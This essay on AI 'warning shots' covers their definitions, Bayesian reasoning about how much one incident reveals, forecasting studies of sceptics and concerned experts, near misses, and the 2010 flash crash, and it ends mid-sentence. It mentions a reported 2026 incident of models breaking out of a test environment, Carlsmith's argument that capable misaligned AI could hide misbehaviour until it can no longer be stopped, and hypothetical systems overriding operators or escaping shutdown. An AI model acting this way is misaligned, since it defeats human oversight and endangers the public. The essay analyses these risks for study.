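# What an AI-caused market crash, power failure or pandemic would reveal about catastrophic risk

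## What is an AI warning shot?

An AI warning shot is an event, short of a catastrophe, that involves an AI system and gives people reason to think a much worse event is possible. The phrase comes from soldiers and police. In *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy think tank, Steven M. Kelly describes a literal warning shot as a last-ditch effort before escalation and says police agencies rarely if ever authorise it. The analogy is loose, because a literal warning shot is deliberate and meant to miss, whereas an AI accident is unintended and may well harm people.

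AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's first use in writing on AI safety to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the world might not manage to respond to failing AI systems until it had seen a clear warning shot. Others have since been more hopeful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build AI with general, human-like abilities, describes a common prediction that a limited disaster will come first, serve as AI's "Chernobyl moment" and push the rivals into cooperating.

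### Two senses of the term

Writers disagree about whether a warning shot has to hurt anyone. In the broad sense, according to a footnote on AISafety.info, a warning shot is any AI-caused event that inspires concern. In the narrow sense, the event must have disastrous consequences, such as mass death. If an AI system tried to break out of its safeguards and its operators caught it before it did any damage, that would be a warning shot only in the broad sense.

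Many people use the broad sense. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies the term even to misbehaviour that researchers deliberately provoke in contained tests. *Preparing for a warning shot* requires only "a non-existential public display of misalignment", where misalignment means pursuing goals that conflict with what developers or users intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls a July 2026 incident a warning shot, in which the company's own models broke out of a test environment and into another firm's systems.

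EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a topic entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines the term in the narrow sense, as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. The entry uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, harmful or not, such as the publication of an exceptionally persuasive book. A "fire alarm" is a warning sign that creates common knowledge, meaning that everybody sees the danger and knows that everybody else sees it. In practice, people use the three terms interchangeably.

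Another approach defines a warning shot by its effect on opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, asked for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics, such as government officials and AI researchers who dismiss existential risk from AI. Christiano replied that this was a high bar, which COVID-19 would probably fail to meet as a warning shot about pandemics. The definition also rules out an ignored warning shot, since an event counts only once it has persuaded people, so we could not use the term to ask whether governments would heed one. It seems better to define a warning shot as an event that gives people a *reason* to expect worse, whether or not they act on it.

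Papers also set very different thresholds for "catastrophe". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts it at around a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives no number and describes exceptionally destructive events that persistently affect many people over a wide area. A lower threshold is more useful for thinking about what governments prepare for. It would include harm on the scale of a major disaster or worse, such as mass deaths or the lasting loss of essential services. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

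By these definitions, a market crash that reverses within days falls short of a catastrophe, and so does a single night without electricity. A man-made disease would be a warning shot if health services contained the outbreak, but a catastrophe if it spread around the world. In that case it would be a warning only of something even worse.

### Evidence and political shock

People want a warning shot to reveal something true about the danger and to prompt governments to act. These are quite different aims, but they are easy to confuse.

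An event is evidence about a danger if hearing of it should make a careful observer think the danger more or less likely. This depends partly on what the observer already expected. A minister who had thought the event impossible may have a lot to reconsider. Someone who fully expected it learns nothing from it, which is why a 2026 essay, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, makes surprise a condition for a warning shot.

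A political shock is an event that changes what governments do. It can frighten voters, embarrass officials, or give a politician an opening to pass a law that was already drafted. It can do this without providing new information, and even if people are wrong about the cause. According to the same essay, a political response requires people to perceive AI as the cause, but "it is not critical that AI was actually responsible". AI's actual contribution is central, however, when the event is used as evidence.

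Some events have shocked the public while providing hardly any evidence about the danger people came to fear. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by the research group AI Impacts, rates technological scares by their relevance to the danger activists were fighting, the harm they did and the policies that followed. Mad cow disease rates low on relevance to genetically modified food. It spread because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal, which had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Yet between 1996 and 1999 opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries, and national bans led to a de facto moratorium across the European Union. The catalogue links this outcome both to mad cow disease and to Dolly the cloned sheep, who harmed nobody. A catalogue of this sort can't rule out that European opinion would have soured anyway, but it is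 hard to see how either event could have taught a careful observer much about the safety of modified maize.

An event can also provide strong evidence of a danger without shocking many people. In 2015 attackers broke into the information systems of three Ukrainian energy distribution companies and cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. This was direct proof that hackers could cause a blackout, but according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, it made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, was less technically impressive. The attackers compromised the company's billing systems but never reached the pipeline's controls. Even so, the company suspended operations, drivers queued and bought fuel in panic, and the White House intervened. The disruption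 to people's daily lives seems to have mattered more than what the attack proved hackers could do.

### How AI systems come to do harm

What an event is evidence *of* depends on how the harm came about, and the possible routes have little in common.

People can seldom write down exactly what they want from a machine, so they give it a measurable stand-in, called a proxy objective. A system can satisfy this objective while defeating its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of research on general-purpose AI, calls this problem goal misspecification. In a standard example, which OpenAI still uses, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. The software had no fault in the usual sense, since it found a way to score highly, but the score was a poor measure of racing.

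Christiano gives examples closer to public life. Reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real command of resources. Human institutions already tend to pursue what they can count. Christiano argues that machine learning makes this worse because it can search through an enormous number of strategies, including ones that no official would have thought of or dared to try.

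A benign objective is a goal that looks harmless to the people who set it, such as "sell these shares cheaply" or "keep the grid in balance". Such a goal is usually a proxy for what those people want, and it stays harmless only while pursuing it also serves that purpose.

Misuse is another matter altogether, since the system may work perfectly. Somebody sets out to do harm and deliberately uses AI for it. How easily they can do so depends partly on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run it. With a closed model the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, so it can block dangerous requests and look for suspicious users. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run outside the developer's supervision. (It need not be open source, because many developers publish the weights and hold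 back the training code and data.)

Open weights let researchers inspect a model, and they let people without hundreds of millions of dollars adapt one to a neglected language or a local need. They also let a determined user retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer will probably never know, and it cannot recall the copies. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a closed model's safeguards may not protect against a particular ability for long.

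Harm can also come from many systems at once, each doing roughly what its owner wants. This is mostly a concern about AI agents, which take actions in the world rather than only producing text. One agent's error can become the next agent's input, and agents that share an underlying model may all make the same mistake at once. Christiano imagines a cascade in which a local shock throws a few automated systems off course, their behaviour enlarges the shock, and further systems then face conditions unlike anything in their training. An investigator who examined each system separately might find little wrong with any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence so far of such failures in systems in use.

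Any of these routes could, in a bad enough case, lead to loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term more strictly, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity.

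Researchers at IST grade loss of control on five levels. At Level 3, people can still intervene to correct the system and reverse what is happening, but at Level 4 that ability begins to break down, perhaps because the system is concealing what it does or working against the safety mechanisms. By this test, a program that loses a fortune before somebody shuts it down has failed badly, but its owners have not lost control of it. They would have lost control if the program had kept itself running after they tried to shut it down.

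### Three scenarios

The three events that follow are hypothetical, but publications on AI risk discuss similar ones. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse AI risks, includes power grid failures and the release of novel pathogens among its examples of possible AI catastrophes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies financial services and energy management as settings where an AI agent's mistakes could do damage before anyone could intervene.

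A pension fund wants to sell a large block of shares without driving down the price, and gives the job to an AI trading agent. The fund scores the agent by comparing the price it gets with the market's average price over the day. This score is flawed because an agent that sells quickly in the morning, and so drives prices down for the rest of the day, will beat the average by a wide margin. When the agent does this, other firms' programs react to the fall by selling too, some because they share an underlying model, and prices collapse within minutes. The crash results from both the agent's pursuit of a proxy objective and an interaction between systems that no firm intended.

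In a hypothetical power cut, a grid operator has put an AI system in charge of balancing supply and demand at the lowest cost. On a freezing evening a power station fails, and the system has to disconnect some customers at once or risk losing the whole network. Its objective includes power and cost, but not whether people's lives depend on the electricity. The cheapest line to cut happens to feed two hospitals. The system cuts it and the grid stays up, which counts as a success under its objective, but the hospitals now depend on backup generators that might not start. This is another example of the proxy route alone. It would start to become loss of control only if the operators tried to reconnect the hospitals and the system kept overriding them.

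The pathogen scenario is a case of misuse. A small group downloads an open-weight model and removes the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. They then use it for expertise they lack as they make and release an infectious agent. No company can see what they ask. Unlike the pension fund and the grid operator, which started with benign objectives and got outcomes they never wanted, this group intends the harm, and the model gives them the help they ask for.

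## How much can one event tell us about the risk of catastrophe?

How far an event should change somebody's mind depends on what they believed beforehand, and on how well the event distinguishes a dangerous world from a safe one. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives a hypothesis before the event, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. Odds are another way of writing a probability, so a 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the event is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

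Suppose that a certain kind of accident has a 50% chance of happening in the next few years if AI is on course to cause an existential catastrophe this century, and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 20, or 2.5. If the accident happens, someone who had put the risk of catastrophe at 20% should multiply their prior odds of 0.25 by 2.5, which gives odds of 0.625, or a probability of about 38.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points and ratios.

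| Risk before the event | After a ratio of 1 | After a ratio of 2.5 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 11.6% | 34.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 38.5% | 71.4% |

A sceptic who moves from 0.1% to 0.25% has multiplied their odds by the same amount as someone who moves from 20% to 38.5%, though the sceptic can look stubborn by comparison. They still disagree because their starting estimates were far apart, and one event of this strength isn't enough to bring them together.

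An event that both sides expected has a ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. If people who think AI is safe would have given the event a 90% chance, for example, the ratio can't be higher than 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1. The number of deaths matters only if a deadlier event is also more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one.

Surprise makes a high ratio possible but doesn't guarantee one. An accident with a 5% chance in the dangerous world and a 2% chance in the safe one would surprise nearly everybody, but its ratio is also 2.5. An accident with a 1% chance in both worlds would be even more surprising, but it would provide no evidence about which world we are in.

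The ratio also depends on the hypothesis, so it only makes sense to call an event a warning shot for a specific risk. A pathogen that a small group made with a model's help could be strong evidence about misuse but almost none about loss of control. For loss of control, a trading crash that both sides expected would have a ratio near 1, while a grid system that kept overriding its operators would have a much higher ratio.

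Several events together can provide stronger evidence than one. Three independent accidents with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 each have a combined ratio of about 15.6, which would raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1.5%. However, if the three accidents have the same underlying cause, the evidence they provide is closer to that of a single accident.

### What forecasters said would change their minds

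Nobody can look these ratios up, so the best available substitute is to ask people what they would believe if a given event happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, did this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 concerned about it.

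Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events over a year or two, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. The researchers chose the two groups because their views differed, so neither is a fair sample of forecasters or AI experts.

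The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum, and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks in which each had to summarise the other's views. By the end, both groups could state their opponents' arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly changed. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them attributed this to how politicians and the public had begun to respond to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

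The researchers also wanted to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would shift people's forecasts. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Nearly all of these would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of another four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event it described was, and then how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

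Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer should shift a forecast on average, which favours events that are informative and reasonably likely. Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, those people were other superforecasters, and for the concerned group, they were five well-known alignment researchers.

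METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question that would do most to bring the two groups' forecasts together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would have raised their risk forecast from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Most of that would come from concerned participants lowering their forecasts if the answer was no.

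Participants in the study also answered questions directly about warning shots. One was about a single event in which an AI system kills more than 10,000 people or does more than $10 billion of damage within three days. Another was about "escalating warning shots", which required two events. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage, again within three days. Participants answered the question about escalating warning shots in both the ten-minute and one-hour formats.

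| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single warning shot | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
| Escalating warning shots (ten minutes) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 9% | 37% |
| Escalating warning shots (one hour) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| METR finds dangerous abilities (one hour) | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |

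The figures are medians, and should be compared with starting forecasts of 0.10% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group.

Sceptics in the study said they would go from 0.10% to 0.25% after a single event with a threshold of 10,000 deaths. For escalating warning shots, they gave 0.32% after ten minutes' thought and 1.3% after an hour's. The move to 0.32% is still small, but the move to 1.3% multiplies their odds by about 13, which is a large response to evidence even though the result is low because they started so low. Some online discussion of the study has mistakenly treated the 0.25% as their answer for a case in which AI had killed 100,000 people or done more than $10 billion of damage, and has used it to argue that sceptics are nearly immovable.

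People can also easily imagine something worse than the question required. Either deaths or damage could meet each threshold, so two expensive failures that killed nobody would have been enough. The researchers ruled out falls in a company's market value, so a stock market crash would not have counted by itself. A terrorist's bioweapon would have counted if AI had made it much more dangerous than the terrorist could have made it without AI. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people probably filled in unspecified details to suit their expectations. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe will picture the mildest event that fits the wording, while someone who thinks it is dangerous will picture a frightening one, so two people can give different answers without disagreeing about any particular event.

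Sometimes participants agreed about the event and still drew opposite conclusions. Another question asked whether the world economy would grow to at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. One concerned participant, whom the study calls Vincent, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 60% if this happened and about 14% if it didn't, because such growth would mean that very powerful AI existed. Another, Stella, put it at 1% if it happened and about 20% if it didn't. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she took the growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful systems. Both reasoned properly from different ideas of how a catastrophe would happen, so the likelihood ratio is far above 1 for Vincent and far below 1 for Stella.

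### A later study with smaller samples

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for informative events more systematically. They interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts, and asked each to trace a path of increasingly strong signs that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and asked eight superforecasters and a separate group of 11 experts to assess a selection. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at about 17%.

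Among possible events before 2030, both groups expected to learn most from what the study calls an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". In this event, AI systems prevent a substantial part of a country's population from using their money, voting, moving freely, getting online or taking certain homes and jobs. In one version, AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. On average, the superforecasters said such an event would multiply their estimate of the risk by 13, and the experts said by 1.9.

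The 13 comes almost entirely from one forecaster, who would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase. The other seven forecasters' estimates would, on average, have stayed the same. The expert figure comes from only five people. McCaslin and colleagues tell readers not to put much weight on the ratings, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The study is also not independent of the earlier one, because all eight superforecasters took part in both.

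With those cautions, the answers fit the rule that people learn less from what they already expect. One question described a costly incident after which developers or other experts conclude that a leading company's AI behaved deceptively. The experts gave this a 66% chance by 2030 and said it would raise their estimate of the risk by only a tenth. The superforecasters gave it a 32% chance and said it would roughly triple theirs. If such an incident barely changes the estimates of the most worried people, those estimates may already account for it.

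Seven of the superforecasters answered another survey in early 2024, when their average estimate of the risk had risen to 0.94%. The whole increase came from two people, who moved from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that these two may have been reacting to events since the previous summer, or just to thinking through the scenarios. All these forecasts were made before the incidents of 2026, so they show what people expected to learn from a warning shot before they had seen much like one.

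### What an event reveals and what it provokes

In the one-hour version of the question about escalating warning shots, the concerned group's forecast of catastrophe surprisingly falls from 25% to 17% given a warning shot in which AI kills 100,000 people. This is probably because the forecast combines two effects of a warning shot. The warning shot reveals something about how dangerous AI is, which should usually raise the forecast, but it may also provoke governments and companies into making AI safer, which should lower it.

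These effects can cancel out. Suppose an observer puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if governments carry on as they are, and an accident with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 raises that estimate to 38.5%. If the accident also frightens governments into measures that halve the risk, the observer's forecast falls to about 19%. This is slightly lower than before the accident, even though the observer now thinks AI is much more dangerous without those measures. Someone who saw only the two forecasts could wrongly conclude that the observer had learned almost nothing from the accident.

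Rosenberg and colleagues were aware of the problem and use regulation as an example. New AI rules might reduce the risk, but a government's decision to pass them could be a sign that AI had developed in alarming ways, so a forecaster might reasonably report a higher risk in a world with the rules than in one without them. They believe most participants' forecasts took everything into account, so they decline to say whether participants thought any given event would be good or bad in itself.

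The split within the concerned group fits this explanation. Only seven of them answered the one-hour question, of whom three would have become more worried and four less. Among the sceptics, eight of the 11 would have become more worried, but some of them also considered how people would respond. One, called Blake in the study, thought that a limited warning shot "could decrease risk if it raised enough of an alarm". Another, James, compared humanity to an immune system and said that "it's not sufficient that an AI does something bad" for the forecast to go up. James would also have needed to see people fail to deal with it.

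James's forecast was low partly because safety researchers had high forecasts and were therefore working hard on the problem. James noticed that if everyone adopted the low forecast and stopped work, it would no longer be justified. Similarly, a government that relaxes after reading that "the risk after a warning shot is 17%" could make that figure too low, since it may already assume that the government won't relax.

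One way to avoid this problem is to specify the response as part of the question. McCaslin and colleagues asked about a scenario, set before 2050, in which AI systems cause more than a million deaths that no human intended, and a panel of experts later judges that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of it happening again. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance and said on average that it would multiply their estimate of the risk by 23, the largest increase in the study. Only seven people answered, and one strong opinion again accounts for much of the average.

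This question is better because nobody can answer it by assuming that governments will respond effectively. But it covers only the worst case, and a failed response is itself alarming, so we can't attribute the 23 to the deaths alone. A cleaner design would ask about the same million deaths twice, once with an effective response and once without, and separately ask how likely the effective response was. Neither study did that, so we have no good estimate of how much forecasters think a warning shot would *reveal*.

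### Is silence a sign of safety?

The absence of an accident is also evidence, and it is reassuring to the extent that an accident would have been likely in a dangerous world. In the first example above, the accident had a 50% chance in the dangerous world and a 20% chance in the safe one. The chances of no accident are therefore 50% and 80%, a ratio of 0.625, and someone who began with a 20% probability that the world is dangerous should lower it to about 13.5%. For the rarer accident, with chances of 5% and 2%, the ratio is 95 to 98, or about 0.97, and the same person should lower it only to 19.5%.

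In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith gives a reason why a period without warnings might not be reassuring. A system with the wrong goals and little understanding of its situation will misbehave where people can see it and learn from it. A more capable system may understand that its operators would retrain it or shut it down, and so behave well until they no longer can. If so, warnings could become rarer as AI becomes more dangerous, and we could infer little from a quiet period about which kind of system we had.

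This reasoning led one of the concerned participants in the 2023 study, identified as Ume, to a surprising conclusion. Ume's forecast of existential catastrophe was initially 60%, but would have fallen to 3% if METR found that models could copy themselves, gather resources and escape shutdown. Ume argued that a hostile system with those abilities would have to be rather stupid to show them to its testers, so a system that did was probably friendly. Eight of the 11 participants in the concerned group and nine of the 11 sceptics would instead have become more worried. The same finding can therefore raise or lower a person's forecast, depending on whether they expect dangerous systems to hide their abilities.

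The sceptics can reply that years without harm are some evidence of lower risk. The rules of probability support them, because if seeing a warning shot would raise somebody's estimate of the risk, not seeing one has to lower it, at least slightly. Someone who treats misbehaviour as evidence of danger can't also treat good behaviour as evidence that the AI is being cunning. The concerned group's forecasts were consistent with this reasoning. Their median would have fallen from 25% to 22.8% if METR or a similar organisation had found no such abilities by the end of 2030.

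That is a small reduction for seven years of waiting, but small reductions add up. Suppose the rarer accident above has a 5% chance *each year* in the dangerous world and a 2% chance in the safe one. Ten quiet years would then lower somebody's probability of being in the dangerous world from 20% to about 15.5%. If the chances were 50% and 20% a year, ten quiet years would lower it to below 1%. People who expect frequent warnings should therefore be ready to change their minds quite soon if none arrive.

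Sceptics also make a broader argument from history. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that no technology capable of killing more than a million people has ever been cheap and easy to copy, and that nobody has ever built a machine with general, human-like intelligence. On this view, the burden of proof falls on anyone who predicts a break with that record. Blake listed earlier fears that came to little, including the population bomb, the panic over Halley's Comet and the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that many people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000.

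The Y2K bug is a doubtful example because companies and governments spent heavily on repairing their software beforehand. The calm that followed may mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the repairs worked, and we can't tell which from the calm alone. Disasters are hard to interpret for the same reason, since the damage depends on both the danger and the response to it.

Another weakness of the historical record is that a quiet year counts as evidence only if a dangerous system could have caused harm that year and somebody would have noticed. The 1990s had no AI catastrophes, but they also had no AI that could have caused one, so pessimists and optimists would both have predicted a decade without one. Ume doubted that people would think it wise to test for such dangerous abilities in open enough conditions. If Ume is right, a clean record from METR might mean only that nobody had looked.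 I would put weight on quiet years in which capable systems had real opportunities to misbehave and people were watching closely, and very little on the rest.

### Near misses

A near miss, in which a disaster almost happens, falls between a warning shot and no event at all. It should normally raise people's estimate of the danger, because narrow escapes are more common where the hazard is greater. People often lower their estimate instead, because they count the escape as a success.

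In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't.

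The way people hear about a near miss seems to strongly affect how they respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin distinguished near misses that look like disasters that did not occur from those that look like disasters that almost happened. After the first kind, people tended to feel safe and were less inclined to protect themselves, for example by buying flood insurance. When the account made it obvious how close the harm had come, people took more precautions.

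If an AI system tries to escape its safeguards and gets caught, observers could truthfully say either that the safeguards worked or that the system tried to escape. The safeguards' success is evidence about how well the operators can contain a system of that ability, and the attempt is evidence about what the system will do if it gets the chance. A minister who hears only that the safeguards worked may become more confident, when the attempt should have made them less so.

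## Could trading software with a harmless goal crash a market, and what would that show?

Trading software with a harmless goal has already helped crash a market, without using AI. On 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous, a US investment company used a simple program to sell a large number of futures contracts. The Dow Jones industrial average, an index of large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney (2010) reported that about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared. Most of it came back within half an hour.

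The flash crash is the closest real precedent for the pension fund scenario. The company owned shares and had no wish to see prices fall. Its program could not learn, so the case also helps separate what any fast, automated market can do from what AI would add.

### The flash crash, step by step

Staff at the US regulators of share trading (the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC) and futures (the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC) spent almost five months reconstructing the events of May 6, 2010. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the main indices had already fallen more than 4% since the previous close, largely because of worries about European government debt. They then fell another 5–6% in a few minutes.

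The sale began at 2:32 p.m. The company, which the press identified as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Someone who owns shares can sell E-Minis as a kind of insurance, because the seller gains if the index falls. Practical Stock Investing's *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"* values the order at about $4 billion.

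The company chose to sell through a program rather than have a person manage the sale or a broker arrange it as a single block. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program fed orders into the market at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For a sale of this size within the previous year, the same company used a mixture of human judgement and programs that considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours, whereas the whole order on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

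High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use programs that buy and sell within seconds or less, take a tiny profit on each trade, and avoid holding many contracts for long. By 2:41 they had bought about as many contracts as they wanted and had begun to sell. The futures price fell about 3% over the next few minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the equivalent shares, which made share prices fall too.

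Meanwhile the high-frequency traders were passing contracts to one another, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all the trading, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Hardly any of the contracts went to lasting owners, but every trade counted as volume, so the selling program sold faster.

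At 2:45:28 a sudden sell-off triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading. Terrence Duffy (2010), the head of CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told a Senate committee that traders had just sold 1,100 contracts in about half a second and the price had dropped by 12.75 points. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise. The program kept selling as the price recovered, until about 2:51.

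Individual shares went through a second crisis. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening, and some firms withdrew altogether. This left some shares with only "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers posted because the rules required them to quote something. Some people sold shares for a penny each, and others paid $100,000 for one. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

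The 9% rule is a good example of a proxy objective. The company presumably wanted to sell no faster than the market could absorb, and trading volume is usually a reasonable guide to that. On 6 May volume rose partly because nobody wanted to keep the contracts, so the program, working as designed, sold fastest when the market was least able to absorb the sales.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) used transaction records to sort more than 15,000 accounts into six types, and found only 16 that belonged to high-frequency traders. They concluded that these traders, whom many people had blamed, did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues compared 6 May with the three days before and found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.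 The traders had always bought small amounts and quickly sold them again, which was fine on an ordinary day but could not absorb a $4 billion sale.

### A simple model of the feedback

A little arithmetic shows how a rule as mild as "9% of volume" can run away. Suppose that other people trade B contracts a minute whatever happens. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells then changes hands another k times within the minute as fast traders pass it around. So each contract sold adds 1 + k to the volume, and

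next minute's volume = B + 0.09(1 + k) × this minute's volume

If 0.09(1 + k) is below 1, each round of extra trading is smaller than the last and the volume settles at B ÷ (1 − 0.09(1 + k)). If it is above 1, each round is larger and the volume keeps growing. The table shows the results for B = 10,000 when the program starts from an ordinary minute.

| Extra times each contract changes hands (k) | 0.09(1 + k) | Contracts sold per minute, once settled | Time to sell 75,000 |
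|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | about 990 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 0.54 | about 1,960 | 40 minutes |
| 9 | 0.90 | 9,000 | 16 minutes |
| 11 | 1.08 | keeps growing | 11 minutes |

Raising k from 5 to 9 has a much larger effect than raising it from 0 to 5, and once k passes about 10 the selling grows without limit. Someone who had used the program many times in markets where k was 2 or 3 would have had little reason to expect this. A cap of, say, 1,000 contracts a minute would remove the problem at any value of k, and so would an instruction to stop if the price fell too far.

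These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in 2010. The model leaves out prices and treats k as fixed, although traders' willingness to pass contracts around can change from one second to the next. Real trading was also much heavier. CME Group (2010) said the company's sales made up less than 9% of the volume while the program was running, so traders exchanged more than 830,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, or over 40,000 a minute.

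### What learning systems could add

Anyone could have read the 2010 program's rule in a few seconds and, with some thought, seen what was wrong with it. A learning system works out its own rule from experience, and its owners may know that it has scored well so far without knowing what the rule is.

The pension fund scores its agent against the market's average price, which could reward the agent for pushing the price down. Suppose a share starts the day at $100. An agent that sells gradually might get an average of $99 while the market also averages $99, so it scores zero. Another agent sells everything in the first half hour at an average of $97 and pushes the price down to $90, where it stays. The market's average for the day is then about $90.50, so this agent scores $6.50 a share, even though the fund has received $2 a share less. Nobody would deliberately program an agent to do this,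 but one that learned by trial and error could easily discover it.

*Financial Stability in Focus*, published by the Bank of England in April 2025, warned that trading models might also learn that market stress brings opportunities for profit, and then act to make it more likely. An agent that earned most when prices swung wildly could learn to favour trades that cause swings, even if it was not meant to do harm. The Bank was describing a possibility, and did not claim to have caught a model doing this.

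A more ordinary worry is that trading agents may act alike. Thousands of human fund managers read the same news and disagree about it, which is why a seller can usually find a buyer. If many funds rely on a few large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, their agents may reach the same conclusion in the same second. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that agents that react similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original goals.

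In the 2010 crash, fast traders amplified the fall by passing contracts among themselves, and the effect depended on how many were doing it at once. The feedback model suggests that agents that all sell when they see a certain pattern could have the same effect without passing contracts around, because each sale would strengthen the pattern and set off the next.

### Experiments on AI traders

The best-known experiment on learning traders, reported in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), concerns collusion. It starts with a standard economic model of a market in which a few speculators know something about what an asset is worth. A speculator who trades heavily on this knowledge moves the price, which reveals the knowledge to others. If all the speculators hold back, they can share a large profit over time, but each is tempted to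 trade more heavily than the others and take more of it.

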